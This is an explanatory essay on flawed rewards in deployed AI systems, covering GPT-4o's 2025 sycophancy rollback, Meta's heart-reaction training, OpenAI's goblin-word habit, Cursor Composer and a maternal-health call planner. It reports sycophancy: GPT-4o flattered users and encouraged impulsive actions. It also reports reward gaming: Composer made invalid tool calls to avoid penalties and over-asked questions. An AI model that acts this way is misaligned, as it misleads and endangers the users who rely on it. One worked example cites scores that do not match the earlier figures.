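GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Using these ratings as a reward assumes that a response people like is one that helps them. This is often true. For example, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

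A new reward signal can weaken the existing ones even if nobody changes their weights. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the main reward alone. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.5, both answers total 1.05, and at any higher weight the flattering answer scores higher.

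The new version did well in offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company chose to rely on the test results and launched it. No test before launch had measured *sycophancy*, the habit of flattering people and agreeing with them to please them, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it.

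OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI knows from its own records what the update contained, how it scored and what the testers reported. Its explanation of the failure is an inference, which it called an "early assessment". Several changes, including the ratings signal, better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked helpful alone, but OpenAI thinks they may have caused the problem together. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the shift larger. If so, a balanced answer scored below a flattering one, as in the example of 40 against 55. OpenAI did not report training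 an otherwise identical model without the ratings signal, which would have tested that signal's effect directly.

### Who could have known

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone recalled that the team had said a version of the chatbot felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss that version's sycophancy. These accounts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and outsiders can't resolve the conflict without seeing the messages.

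Researchers elsewhere had also published evidence against the assumption. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a later Anthropic study in which models trained on human preferences often favoured well-written flattery over accurate answers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who asks a question also rates the answer. A team could test this by having someone else rate a sample of the same answers.

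OpenAI didn't report how often its testers object to versions that later do well, so it isn't clear that it should always have sided with them. If they object to most versions, an objection is weak evidence. But the A/B tests were also weaker evidence than they seemed. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which largely reflect user approval, and OpenAI had also trained the model partly on user approval. If approval was the wrong measure, the training and the tests would be wrong in the same direction. The offline tests didn't measure sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were the best evidence OpenAI had about it.

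Meta ran a comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight of one reward, the predicted chance that a user would attach a heart to the response. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell at both weights, and helpfulness fell more at the higher one. This supports OpenAI's inference that rewarding user approval can weaken the effect of other rewards, although Meta used a different model and a different signal of approval.

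Meta's data also contained an early sign of trouble, since users often gave hearts to end a conversation on a warm note. A heart could therefore reward a friendly goodbye more than a helpful answer. Models trained with too much weight on hearts repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The team balanced this reward against the others and judged the version with the weight of 0.1 to be the better compromise.

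### What OpenAI has changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, improve its A/B tests, consider an early testing phase for volunteers, and announce even small updates. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

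The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had included that version among the updates he called too sycophantic.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct repair, in which the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it measured these improvements with the scoring method it used in training. If it did, the model may have learned to avoid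 only the kinds of sycophancy that the method detects.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and said that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65–80%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a later OpenAI paper, presents a method for estimating before release how often a model will misbehave in real use. The method clearly outperformed simpler ones for types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half. A method like this could address the gap in the offline tests of April 2025, but only for misbehaviour that someone has thought to define.

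OpenAI still relies on the related assumption that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it has changed how it uses feedback, but also that it tracks return visits as a sign of usefulness. People may also return because they depend on ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use a chatbot more, so the link doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, but it is a good reason not to treat return visits as a simple measure of benefit.

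Some users still disagree with the testers. When OpenAI said it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold (Fortune, 2026). By then, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day.

### A reward for a nerdy style

OpenAI traced a later, less serious fault more thoroughly. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its deployed models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI had trained the model for it with a reward meant to favour a playful, nerdy style.

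Two assumptions were wrong. The first was that a high score meant a nerdy style in general, when the reward also favoured particular words. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets the outputs with those words tended to get a higher reward. This is a version of the comparison in Ng's procedure, with two responses that differ mainly in whether they contain the suspect words.

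The training also relied on the assumption that a habit rewarded under the Nerdy setting would appear only under that setting. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. But during training, creature words also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting. The company had also reused some of the model's outputs as examples for later training, which probably reinforced the habit.

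Users and staff noticed the change in GPT-5.1's language before any test detected it. After the model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked the investigators to measure how often it appeared. Its use had risen by 175%. OpenAI didn't find this alarming, since a single mention was harmless and no test score had fallen. It looked for the cause only months later, after use of the word had increased further.

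In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent not to mention goblins. An editor who had read 50 of the highest-scoring Nerdy responses might well have noticed the repeated words before the first release.

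### Missing penalties in a coding assistant

Composer is a model in the programming tool Cursor that writes and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training the model on the reactions of live users and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The paper reports two faults in the reward.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to make a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format. The team assumed that examples with invalid calls were useless data and discarded them. But a discarded example could never lower the model's score. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and a hard task has a 20% chance of success. A valid attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid call has roughly the same effect as a score of 0. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to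 fail. The team fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

The other fault came from a reward based partly on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Programmers want questions when a request is ambiguous, but this reward didn't penalize asking too many. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. A programmer could have predicted both faults if someone had asked her how to avoid ever being penalized. The team doesn't report how long either fault lasted or how many users it affected.

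Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such faults easier to catch, because users trying to get work done won't put up with them, so each one becomes a bug report. This argument is persuasive for broken tool calls, which annoy people at once, but much weaker for faults that users enjoy, as the GPT-4o episode shows. It depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is the assumption in question.

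### A dynamics model with one week of history

Documented faults in the state or dynamics of live systems are rarer. One is in SAHELI, which plans health workers' calls to keep mothers in India listening to health messages. Danassis and colleagues found that the programme's records don't fit SAHELI's assumption that only the current week matters.

A health worker could probably have pointed out that a woman who misses one message after months of listening may just have been busy, while one who has missed six in a row may have given up. The model treated them alike because it assumed that only their current state, listening or not listening, mattered. The records contained evidence against this assumption, but earlier systems of this kind had all made it too, partly because the standard method becomes unwieldy without it. Seven weeks of listening or not listening give 2⁷ = 128 possible histories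 instead of two states, even before counting calls. Most women also get at most one call in three months, so there are few examples of what a call does after any particular history.

Danassis and colleagues propose forecasting each woman's listening from her history and ranking the women by a ratio:

priority = weeks until she stops listening if called once now / weeks until she stops if never called

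A retrospective analysis of 2,252 participants over 23 weeks estimated that this rule would have prevented 90.8% more drops in engagement than the deployed one. It also estimated 16.3 more hours of listening in total, which is only about 26 seconds per participant. Nobody received a call because of the new rule, so its benefit in live use is unknown. SAHELI's randomised trial showed that the system was useful despite its one-week model.

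The repair also introduces a new assumption that health workers should check, which is that the proportional increase in a woman's listening time matters more than the number of weeks gained. If a call would extend one woman's listening from 1 week to 3 and another's from 10 weeks to 16, the first woman gets the call because her ratio is higher (3 versus 1.6), even though the second would gain more weeks (6 versus 2). ARMMAN, the non-profit that runs the programme, may prefer to help the women closest to dropping out, but that depends on its goals, which can't be determined from a forecasting model.

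### Why the public record is thin

These few cases can't show how often deployed systems fail, or which assumptions fail most. Most come from language models, where millions of people read the output and some post it online. OpenAI had to explain the GPT-4o update because its users were already complaining in public. If a program that sets prices or runs a warehouse has a bad reward, its operators may be the only people who notice. Reward faults may therefore seem more common than faults in the state or dynamics partly because outsiders can see them more easily.

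Companies have few reasons to publish their failures, and a detailed account can help competitors and may become evidence in court. In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases can't show what the April update did, because the update was live for only a few days and other versions were also sycophantic.

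Companies' published accounts omit much of what an investigator would need. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its repairs, without technical details, and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It was also unclear who had approved the update and what score would have stopped it. Han and colleagues removed the actual rates of heart reactions from one of their graphs. Academic trials tend to be more open because researchers have to account for missing participants, as the Oralytics team did when a fault caused it to lose the data of seven people.

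Many of the best-explained faults never reached a live system. Ji and colleagues could trace the false early departures in the sepsis model to a few lines of data preparation because the code was public and the records were available to researchers. Outsiders usually can't begin Ng's procedure on a commercial system, because it requires the reward function, the predicted returns and a log of what the system did. A company could publish much less and still be informative. For the GPT-4o update, outsiders could check whether the ratings signal had reversed the ranking of balanced and flattering answers if they had each reward signal's scores for a few dozen pairs of such answers.
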